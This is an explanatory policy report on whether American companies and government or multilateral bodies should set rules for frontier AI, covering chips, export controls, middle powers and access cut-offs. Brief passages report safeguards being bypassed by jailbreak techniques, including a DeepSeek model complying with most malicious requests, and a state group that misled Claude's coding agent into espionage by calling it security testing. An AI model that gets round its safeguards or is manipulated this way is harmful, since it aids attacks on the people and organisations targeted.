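# Who should govern AI: American companies and their government, or many states together

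## What the dispute is about and who the parties are

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. One of its main international disputes is over who should make the rules for the most capable models. A few companies in the United States make these models, Chinese companies are behind them, and people in almost every country use them. Under US-centred governance, American companies, the American government or a group it leads would make the most important rules, and other states would adopt them. Under multilateral governance, states would write the rules as formal equals in institutions open to all or most of them. Most actual proposals combine elements of both, and each label covers quite different arrangements.

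### What a frontier model is and how people get one

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from drafting a contract to writing software. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can drop out of the category without changing. Legislators wanted a measurable definition and settled on the amount of computation used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, carries "systemic risk". Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, use California's threshold to decide which countries have a frontier developer, a company that trains frontier models.

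In training, the developer's computers adjust the model's parameters, or "weights", which are billions or trillions of numbers, until its output is good enough. Leading models learn from tens of trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) over more than 100 days, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The result is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model.

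The model file usually stays on the developer's servers. Users send requests through a website, or their software sends them through an application programming interface (API), and they receive only the answer. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse a customer or switch the model off. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 that Stanford HAI counted, 45 were released through an API.

A cloud company may also operate between the developer and the user, renting out machines and selling access to models that run on them. The data centre can then be in the customer's own country but controlled from another. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, includes such a case in its Sovereign AI Index. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* describes Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign" AI cloud as an Oracle installation with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. Both companies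 are American.

The remaining route is to publish the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and run it without the developer's permission or servers, and no one can recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. People disagree about how much that lead is worth to a user, which is known as the frontier premium.

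### Where a rule can apply

A government can act on the chips, on training, on release or on use, and very few governments can act on all four.

Control of the AI supply chain is most concentrated in chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, which makes fabrication a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain that so few parties control that any of them can stop the rest. The US government uses this chokepoint through export controls, which are legal requirements to obtain a licence before supplying a product or service to foreigners. The controls have held China back. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts Huawei's 2026 output of AI computing power at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. But smugglers have evaded the controls, and Epoch's median estimate is that they had brought China the equivalent of 660,000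 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's total.

A rule on training applies while the developer is determining what the model will be able to do. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, but someone may produce them wherever the model is available. The country where the harm occurs therefore often has no authority over its cause.

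A government can regulate a model's release by requiring tests beforehand or limiting who may have the model. The American government did the latter in June 2026, when its order cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's Claude models. Such rules work only while the developer still controls the weights.

Every state can forbid an employer or a hospital on its own territory to use AI in certain ways, whoever built the system. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, none of them home to a frontier developer by the Californian measure. Prohibitions there address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. The weakness of such prohibitions is that a state can enforce them only after somebody has misused a system. Until then, these states depend on safeguards that the developers designed, and the *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated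 attackers given ten attempts got past such safeguards about half the time.

The United States has some control at every point, while most other countries have firm control only at the last. Much of the dispute over who should govern AI is about whether to accept that as the starting position or try to change it.

### Who has the chips, the models and the money

CNAS places 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI in the United States and China. The figure comes from Epoch AI data from May 2025, when the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where the chips went. It put 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The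 two methods are too different for the gap between 90 and 82 per cent to show a decline in the two countries' combined share. On either estimate, all other countries together have between a tenth and a fifth.

Computing power located in one country can be owned by a company from another. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

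The pattern is similar for AI models, though the American lead is smaller. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from France and Canada. Companies made more than 90 per cent of the notable models worldwide. Stanford HAI hand-picks models for state-of-the-art results, historical importance or many citations, so the count is better evidence of who is active in the field than of who is ahead.

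Private investment is the most lopsided measure and probably the most misleading. Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1. But Stanford HAI warns that the comparison leaves out China's state "guidance funds", which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The investment has also not produced a proportionate lead in model performance. The Next Web (2026), citing the same Stanford figures in April, put the American advantage at under three percentage points. The money does pay for hardware, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone, about 2 per cent of US GDP.

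Other governments have responded with "sovereign AI", which in practice means national control over some part of the supply, such as data centres, models or data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. More than three-fifths of them disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have at least one American partner. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The models that countries train from scratch are all far behind the frontier, though some are good enough for particular jobs, such as the one that the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted to translate confidential documents. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) is roughly right that a state of ordinary means can control where models run, what data they can access and how people use them,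 but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

### Middle powers, by two definitions

The states that rank between the two AI powers and the many countries with little influence over either are often called middle powers. *The Middle Power Moment* (Patrick, 2026) traces the term to the sixteenth-century Italian diplomat Giovanni Botero, who placed such states between the great and the small and thought them strong enough to stand without help. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived it after the Second World War to claim a role for their countries in the United Nations. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, defines middle powers as states that cannot impose their preferences on the world or even on their region but, unlike minor powers, have the diplomatic capacity to influence particular fields and a record of using it.

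There is no agreed list of middle powers or threshold for being one. A government can declare itself a middle power, or decline the title because it hopes for a higher status. The diplomatic definition credits middle powers with solving problems for the common good, which Patrick concedes makes it subjective and possibly self-serving.

Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power by its position in the AI economy rather than by its diplomacy. Such a state hosts no frontier developer, but its market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models. They chose this definition over an older one, "the most advanced economies" outside the United States and China, because the older one would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample. Four states show how much positions in the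 AI economy differ. The investment figures are from Stanford HAI.

| State | In diplomacy | In the AI economy | Private AI investment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Former great power with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council; may resist the label | Middle power, but a borderline case because of Mistral AI | $4.4bn |
| Canada | Long-standing claimant to the label | Middle power, but a borderline case because of Cohere | $4.3bn |
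| India | Regards itself as a future great power; may resist the label | Middle power, with more sovereign AI projects (11) than any other country | $4.1bn |
| Australia | Long-standing claimant; its minister Herbert Evatt used the term at the UN's founding | Middle power, and not a borderline case | $2.5bn |

Mistral and Cohere both train general-purpose models, but on outside estimates neither company had passed 10²⁶ operations by the end of July 2026. But Epoch AI's database of computing clusters includes a one-gigawatt campus in France, planned for 2028, with Mistral as a user. One large training run would then take France out of the category, even if its diplomacy stayed the same. Authors also differ on which countries belong. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as examples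 of "middle AI powers", but not Canada or Australia.

The economic definition of a middle power is more useful for the question of who should make the rules, because it picks out states that share the problem of dealing with models they did not build and companies they cannot license. It is a poor guide to which of these states could organise the others, and the diplomatic tradition still helps with that question. In this report, a middle power is therefore a state or bloc that has no frontier developer but has enough market, industry, expertise or diplomatic weight to influence how AI is used and governed.

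### Five arrangements under two names

People who favour "American leadership" may mean any of three things. One is company self-regulation, in which the developer writes its own safety policy, decides which tests a model must pass and chooses its customers. Other governments may complain but have no part in these decisions. Segal thinks such firms could set standards that pre-empt governments, and could cut a weaker state off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or content moderation.

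Direction by the US government is different because it also binds the companies. In July 2025 the White House issued an AI Action Plan with three executive orders, on data centres, exports and government procurement. Such orders affect foreign states, which have no formal say in them.

Washington can also assemble a US-led group. In December 2025, several countries signed the Pax Silica declaration, on supply chains for chips and other AI hardware, at a summit the State Department convened. Governments choose whether to join such a group and can bargain over their entry, but Washington largely sets the agenda.

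"Multilateralism" also has more than one meaning. Some of its supporters mean a coalition of middle powers, a small group that acts without waiting for universal agreement. Patrick points out that such groups can grow. The Financial Action Task Force began as a G7 project against money laundering and now has forty members, and the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council have endorsed its standards. Coalitions can also fail, as the Franco-German "Alliance for Multilateralism" did after about forty countries attended its launch in 2019, partly because some American allies were afraid of offending Washington. The European Union is much more closely integrated than either group, since its members make binding law together.

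Others take "many states" to mean institutions open to every country. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly approved an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Stanford HAI. Every member state can take part in these two bodies, which exist to advise and discuss, not to regulate developers in California.

Outsiders most easily miss the difference between the companies and their government. In late 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal writes that the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, even while Anthropic's Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. A foreign ministry that trusted Anthropic's policy on weapons had no reason to assume that the American government shared it. Likewise, an ally may welcome Washington's export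 controls on China and still not want Google or OpenAI to write the safety rules for its hospitals.

### Being consulted, having a vote, having a veto

An offer of "a say" in AI rules can mean anything from consultation to a veto. Suppose the UN Security Council were considering a resolution on AI. In a year when Australia was not a member, it might be invited to speak, but the members could ignore what it said. In a year when it held one of the ten elected seats, it would have one of fifteen votes and could still lose. France, as a permanent member, could block the resolution alone. India has served as an elected member and wants a permanent seat. According to Patrick, Pakistan opposes its bid, and the other leading candidates also face opposition from rivals in their own regions.

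The United States also has a veto, so the Council could not bind American developers against Washington's wishes. Belonging to a universal institution does not by itself give a state power over the most important AI companies.

A party can have leverage without any formal standing. Leverage is the ability to change another party's decisions by granting, withholding or threatening to withhold something that party needs. For example, Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, but a Taiwanese company makes almost every leading AI chip.

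## The arguments for and against American leadership

People want the United States to lead on AI rules for different reasons, and their critics are just as divided. An official may care mainly about China, while a developer may care mainly about workable safety tests. Setting out each case as premises makes it easier to see who believes what, and which of those beliefs could be proved wrong by events.

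### The case for American leadership

1. A government can bind a developer most effectively on its own territory.
2. American companies make most frontier models.
3. Those companies have most of the technical knowledge that good rules require.
4. Institutions open to every state act too slowly.
5. If the United States does not lead, China will.

If all five hold, American companies, their government or a group it leads should make the rules that matter.

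The Trump administration relies most on the claim about China. Its AI Action Plan aims to export American AI, strengthen export controls and counter Chinese influence in international bodies, according to Scott and Pan's *Allies and partners* (2026). The developers want American leadership too. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

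Segal, at the Council on Foreign Relations, bases his argument on what the companies know and on the lead that two countries hold in AI models. He wants Washington to build close, predictable relations with the developers, and warns that politicising those relations would slow innovation and reduce foreigners' trust in American technology. He treats the question of whether companies or the state should govern AI as unsettled, even inside the United States.

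The Atlantic Council, a Washington foreign-policy institute, ran a commission on AI from October 2025 to June 2026, with members from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. The commission's final report, *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), treats American leadership as the goal and allies as the way to keep it. In the chapter on allies, Scott and Pan call equipping partners with purely American technology "not an effective approach". They want the United States and its allies to write safety and security standards together. Of the main American proposals, this one gives other states the largest role, though the commission still measures success by American competitiveness.

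### Territory, market share and knowledge

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the clearest version of the territorial premise in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He compares frontier models to aircraft, which American regulators can ground. He wants independent testers to examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that would speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. A state without authority over the developer could not run such a scheme, because the tests come before anyone abroad has the model.

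But a state with a large market can also bind foreign companies. Franklin (2026), in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that middle powers require safety disclosure and incident reporting from every developer that operates in their territory. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that access to the European market has already changed how large American technology companies behave. However, a developer can keep a model out of a demanding market, and Brookings describes regulation without independent capability as "dependence management". Conditions of sale also don't reach a model that the developer uses only internally. The premise is therefore strong for tests before release and much weaker for rules on products. Even where it holds, Washington may choose to do very little.

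Stanford HAI's count of notable models supports the claim that American companies make most frontier models. But people may mostly use other models. The Atlantic Council cites data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many different models. Chinese open-source models rose from 1.2 per cent of use there at the end of 2024 to 30 per cent during 2025. OpenRouter's customers are not a representative sample of the world's AI users, but the change is large. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Chinese models can reshape the global order without beating American ones if they are useful and easy to get.

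Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, answers that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed frontier ones, and that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models to themselves. Who builds the strongest models matters most for a rule against help with biological weapons, but for a rule on chatbots in schools, which models the schools use matters more. Those may well be cheap Chinese models running on a local server.

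Good evidence supports the premise about knowledge. Segal writes that the people who understand what models can and cannot do are mainly in the companies that build them. He compares about $3.3 billion of federal non-defence spending on AI research in 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. The government has also had trouble keeping experts. According to the Atlantic Council, the government recruited two hundred AI specialists from the private sector in 2024, and many left during the staff cuts of 2025.

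But this evidence supports the companies more than it supports Washington, and the companies would be writing their own rules. Amodei proposes that outside testers do the evaluations and the government make the decision. This addresses the conflict of interest, but it also weakens the premise as an argument for American leadership in particular, since any government with good testers and enough access could do the same. Britain already carries out advanced evaluations, and Scott and Pan want it and the United States to share the results with other countries.

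### Slow institutions and the Chinese alternative

Amodei complains that legislatures, including the US Congress, are slow, and compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The problem is worse for a body that needs nearly two hundred governments to agree. The Atlantic Council counted about eighteen frontier models released during its commission's eight months, roughly one every two weeks. Franklin wants multilateral rules but calls this a dreadful time to attempt them.

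Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute as a direct reply to Amodei, draws on the history of arms control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections had to work among rivals as well as friends, and they did, imperfectly. Ryan also discusses a case that counts against him. Negotiators spent a decade on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He concludes that work on verification should start early. The episode also suggests that universal bodies are slow partly because powerful members slow them down, which makes it awkward for one of those members to cite slowness as a reason to bypass them.

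Supporters of American leadership disagree about the role of international institutions and treaties. The Atlantic Council's commission advises against retreating from the United Nations, and Scott and Pan hold up the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which fifty-nine states signed in 1968, as an example of what American leadership can do. A treaty could not set the tests for each new AI model, but it could perhaps create a body to set them, as Congress would leave the details to an agency under Amodei's plan.

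The claim about China carries the most weight in Washington. Scott and Pan argue that without American leadership on safety, adversaries would "fill the vacuum" with their own standards and technology. Anthropic notes that only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites US government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The DeepSeek model dates from May 2025 and is now old, and Anthropic competes with the companies it is criticising, but the gap was very wide.

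Critics reply that there are alternatives to American or Chinese leadership. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that treating the race as zero-sum raises the risk of conflict between the two countries, possibly over Taiwan. Brookings describes a third course in which middle powers keep working with American suppliers, use Chinese open-weight models where these are safe and cheap, and build enough capacity of their own to refuse either side. Franklin doubts that an American victory would settle the contest, because China would have strong reasons to speed up its own work and take more risks.

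Anthropic predicts nearly the opposite. It expects that a close race would push developers on both sides to skip safety work, while a lead of 12 to 24 months over China would give democracies time to write rules and a stronger position in talks with Beijing. Nobody has yet had a lead that large in frontier AI, so both predictions are guesses about how the Chinese government would react to losing. China's proposals for governing AI also matter to the claim, since "Chinese leadership" could mean several things.

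### If the leading developers moved to China

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google moved their frontier work to China, along with the staff, the chips and the only copies of the weights, the Chinese government could test models before release, block them, and decide who abroad might use them. If territory determines who should make the rules, Beijing should then make them and Washington should adopt them, but hardly anyone who argues for American leadership would accept that.

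To reject it, they need a reason that does not depend on location. Anthropic's *2028* offers one in its judgement that democratically elected governments, and not authoritarian ones, should be responsible for shaping the rules for AI. This judgement is easy to confuse with the paper's territorial claim, which predicts that the political system in which the most advanced AI is created will shape those rules. If the developers moved to China, the judgement would not change, and the prediction would still hold but become a reason for alarm.

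The argument from jurisdiction and the argument from democratic values also support different conclusions about who should govern AI. The argument from jurisdiction favours whichever state has the developers, so if Mistral became a frontier developer, France would have the best claim to regulate it and the United States would have no special claim. The argument from democratic values favours the United States over China, but not over Canada, Japan or Germany. It also depends on how the American government behaves. Amodei accepts this, and wrote in January 2026 that some safeguards against the abuse of power were already eroding in some democracies.

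A defender can fairly answer that the case never depended on one premise. The United States is currently the only democracy with frontier developers, so both arguments support governance by Washington. Together they make a good case for American testing and licensing of American developers. They do not show that other democracies should adopt rules they had no part in writing, because even a democratic American government has no mandate from Canadian voters. To show that, the defender has to rely on the claims about slow institutions and China, the least certain of the five.

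### From the "entente" to a call for slower development

Amodei based a strategy on the argument from democratic values in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which The Decoder dates to October 2024. Under this strategy, which he called an "entente", a coalition of democracies would secure its AI supply chain and gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only for a time. The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the idea the same year in *The Hopium Wars*, arguing that if the United States races China to artificial general intelligence, "the only winners will be machines".

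Anthropic's position has changed in several ways since the entente was proposed in 2024. In 2025 the company still asked for little more than transparency at home, and supported state laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Its policy on China became stricter. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they were based, and Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the US Senate, said no other frontier developer had done so.

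In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranked the actors he feared might use AI to seize power, placing the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second. He called for firm limits on what democratic governments do with AI to their own citizens, and for an international taboo on the worst uses, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity.

His June 2026 essay kept the coalition, whose members would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. It added that members would coordinate binding safety tests and renounce AI-powered repression, while each kept full authority over its own affairs. Less closely aligned countries could join if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led alliance to President Trump and other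 leaders at a G7 lunch that month. No binding outcome followed, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026).

Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates Amodei's essay to 11 June and the American order against foreign access to two of his company's models to 12 June. The order cut off users in the countries that were supposed to join the American-led coalition.

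Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council on AI*, reported that Amodei was also due to speak to the Council in September with Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Hugging Face. In December he was calling for slower development. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, published in the French journal Le Grand Continent, called this an "aggiornamento", or updating, of his doctrine. He now says that a slowdown needs the major powers to take part. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he would consider a temporary halt if other major countries joined, but doubts that such an agreement would last. He prefers national regulation, controls on chip exports and limits on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

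Anthropic still wants an advantage over China, but now it wants China's cooperation as well. The two aims conflict, since Beijing has little reason to slow down alongside countries that are trying to deny it chips. Anthropic answers that China will negotiate more seriously if it is behind, an untested prediction the company also made in *2028*.

### The case for a wider say

1. People exposed to a risk should have a say in how others control it.
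2. The companies and the American government have interests of their own.
3. Either of them can withdraw permission to use a model.
4. Enforcing rules on AI takes many states.
5. Middle powers together have enough weight to make themselves heard.

The conclusion is that other states should help to make the rules, in a coalition or in an institution open to all.

Ryan argues that countries outside Amodei's coalition would also be exposed to AI's dangers. A pathogen designed with a model's help would spread regardless of which governments belonged to the coalition. Countries with overstretched hospitals, weak cyber defences and economies that depend on a few digital platforms might suffer most. Yet Ryan finds that the developing world appears only once in Amodei's essay, as a recipient of benefits.

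Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, make a broader complaint on behalf of countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have been economically marginalised. They object equally to companies such as Google and OpenAI setting standards in practice and to poorer countries having to follow European law written for other conditions. Their comparison of European and African policy suggests what might change if these countries had a real say. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by how dangerous they are, from minimal to unacceptable risk. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy treats environmental damage, including electronic waste and the threat that data centres pose to water supplies, as one of four main categories of risk, and has a separate category for risks to African values.

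The difficulty with this premise is that governments would have the say, and some do not represent the people at risk. Amodei makes this point about China, whose citizens have no voice in what their government does. Ryan replies, partly on practical grounds, that states are more likely to comply with rules they helped to write. His main example is the nuclear regime, which won very wide participation, although India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

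Some of the best evidence that AI developers have interests of their own comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He includes AI companies in his list of actors who might misuse AI to seize power, and admits that this is awkward for him to say. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

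The American government has different interests too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* reports that, in the dispute over military uses of Claude, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have let it effectively commandeer the model. Amodei refused to give way. Brookings adds that the Pax Silica group is useful against Chinese pressure but reflects a "highly transactional" administration and its contest with China.

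Middle powers have interests too. Scott and Pan describe governments that want to use public contracts to favour domestic firms, and call it sovereignty. A German official who demands a say in AI safety may partly want customers for German software. The better version of the premise is that Congress, the courts and elections, which all restrain the American government to some degree, answer to Americans. A hospital in Kenya that loses access to a model has no say in any of them.

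The June order showed that permission can end, and there are other examples. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of government concerns, and that in July the European Commission was still negotiating for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Scott and Pan find that allies fear a "kill switch" that Washington could use to force a diplomatic agreement.

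The risk of losing customers gives Washington a reason not to use such a switch often, but that reason has not been enough so far. Experts told Axios that deciding access on the fly was already damaging the effort to sell American AI abroad, and the government did it anyway. Scott and Pan describe the decoupling of allies from American infrastructure as "more a risk than a reality" in early 2026. Europe, Japan and South Korea could also retaliate, since American companies depend on their lithography machines, memory chips and production equipment, although Brookings advises them not to make threats.

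The two sides are closer on enforcement than they seem. Anthropic's own paper cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. American law allowed this because it covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. Congress could extend the law, but inspecting the data centres would still require the host governments' help.

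A supporter of American leadership can accept all this and reply that the necessary states are few and mostly friendly. The companies behind the most advanced chips are from the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. This answer works well for export controls but poorly for verification, which, as Ryan says, has to reach the places where the risks are, including countries that no coalition of friendly states would admit. Amodei concedes much the same point when he says that a slowdown needs the major powers.

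The last premise, about the influence of middle powers, is the most disputed. Brookings argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have the capital, talent, industrial data and market size to keep some control over their technology. But it also reports that Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and factories, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which are subject to American export law.

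In *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, Newman (2026), an associate fellow at Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, goes further. She argues that middle powers are preparing for a contest between states when private companies already hold the important positions. She notes that Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual GDP. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because market value reflects many years of expected profits and GDP is one year's output. She is more persuasive when she describes companies doing work that once belonged to intelligence agencies. In September 2026, for instance, Anthropic said it had disrupted an Iranian plot to use Claude to target American warships.

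The June order counts against Newman, however, because one government directive was enough to stop a leading developer from serving its customers. States can still overrule these companies, but in this case the company's home state did so, which is a problem for middle powers.

Segal doubts that middle powers can match the leaders' technology, and they may never catch up if frontier models keep needing enormous amounts of capital and energy and begin to improve themselves. But to be heard, middle powers need only leverage, which can come from access to their markets or from a component that others need. It is less clear that they can use this leverage together than that they have it.

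### Which premises the cases can test

The claim that people exposed to a risk should have a say is a moral one, and no event could refute it. The claim that American companies make most AI models can be checked by counting them. The remaining eight premises are about how governments and companies behave. Events in 2025 and 2026 can do little more than support or weaken these eight, because almost all of those events took place under a single American administration.

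| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A government binds developers best at home | A foreign law changes what an American developer trains or releases worldwide |
| The companies have most of the knowledge | Public or foreign testers find serious faults that the developer missed |
| Universal institutions are too slow | One of them adopts a binding rule that still fits the current models |
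| The alternative is Chinese leadership | States turn away from American suppliers without moving towards China |
| The companies and Washington have their own interests | Either accepts a real cost to protect users abroad |
| Permission can end | A guarantee of continued access holds during a serious dispute |
| Enforcement takes many states | An American rule works abroad without help from other governments |
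| Middle powers have enough weight | They object together, and neither Washington nor the companies change anything |

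## What the worldwide use of American models gives the United States

How much say other states can demand depends partly on how badly they need American models. Washington can attach conditions to the use of a model that a bank or ministry cannot work without, but if the bank can change supplier in a week, the developer has to worry about losing it as a customer. Figures on how many people use AI are the most plentiful evidence of this need, but they aren't enough to determine how great it is.

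### Whose models people use, and where

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) provides the broadest figures. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during the quarter. To make these estimates, Microsoft adjusts anonymised data from its own software for each country's devices, operating systems and number of people online. The world figure was 17.8 per cent, up from 16.3 per cent, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1 per cent, followed by Singapore with 63.4 per cent, and France reached 47.8 per cent. The United States, which makes most of the leading models, ranked 21st with 31.3 per cent.

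Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. A bigger problem for measuring the use of American models is that Microsoft counts AI of any origin. A student in Nairobi who uses DeepSeek counts the same as one who uses ChatGPT, and Microsoft's previous report, *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), tracked DeepSeek's spread in Africa and elsewhere. Microsoft also counts someone who once asked a chatbot for a recipe the same as an engineer who uses one all day.

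Developers' data identify the model being used, but each dataset covers only one company. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025, drawn from about a million conversations with Claude, put the United States at 21.6 per cent of use and India second at 7.2 per cent. Relative to population, Israel and Singapore were among the heaviest users. These figures are more than a year old, and the country breakdown left out companies that reach Claude through the API, which is how a bank usually builds a model into its systems. Technology Magazine's *Microsoft*, an article on the diffusion figures, describes South Korea as the second-largest market for ChatGPT subscriptions. A paid subscription is better evidence than a visit that someone values a service, though subscribers can cancel at the end of the month.

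The use of Chinese open-weight models is harder to measure, because a download can be a brief experiment or the basis of a service with a million users, and nobody can see which. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over the past year on the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of a congressional report. Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that developers had derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China.

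OpenRouter's traffic data come closer to measuring use, but the 30 per cent share for Chinese open models that the Atlantic Council cites looks like a peak. Memorandum, a technology newsletter, reports that these models reached nearly 30 per cent of OpenRouter queries only in some weeks.

None of these sources gives the share of a country's AI work that runs on American models. Even that figure would not establish dependence, since a Norwegian firm may use ChatGPT because it is slightly better than the next product, or because somebody in the office already had an account. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), call a country "sensitive" to a disruption if it suffers before it has had time to adjust, and "vulnerable" if it still suffers afterwards. Counts of users are at best a rough guide to sensitivity.

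### Cutting off and watching

"Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is the best-known account of how one state can use other states' reliance on a shared system. They argue that economic networks tend to develop hubs because each newcomer gains most by connecting where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub, and with agencies able to use that authority, can cut an opponent off, which they call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect.

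Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. They stress that location alone is not enough. Much of the world's internet traffic passed through the United States, so American agencies could easily monitor it, but the US government had no comparable legal means of cutting users off.

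Both effects are possible with a closed AI model, because every request goes to servers that the developer controls. The June 2026 order against foreign access to two Claude models is an example of cutting users off. Users have also been watched, though in the best-documented case a company did the watching. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. The group had told the model that the work was defensive security testing. Anthropic caught the group because it could see what its customers were doing, and it could in principle see what a foreign ministry was doing too. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order American providers to hand over data even if it is stored abroad. How far the US government has used AI traffic for intelligence is not public.

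The comparison with SWIFT is also weaker because customers can leave an American developer one at a time. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a hospital in Lyon gets much the same value from a model whether or not the hospital in Marseille uses it. Popular models do have some pull, and Luong describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption of Chinese open models leads to improvements and then to more adoption. But chip fabrication, with its single dominant company, fits Farrell and Newman's theory much better than the models do.

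Neither effect works on an open-weight model that the customer runs on its own machines.

### The frontier premium and the cost of switching

A customer that is cut off loses the frontier premium and has to pay the switching cost, which includes rewriting software, testing the new model and retraining staff. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment argue that the size of the premium and the speed of AI progress should guide middle powers' choices.

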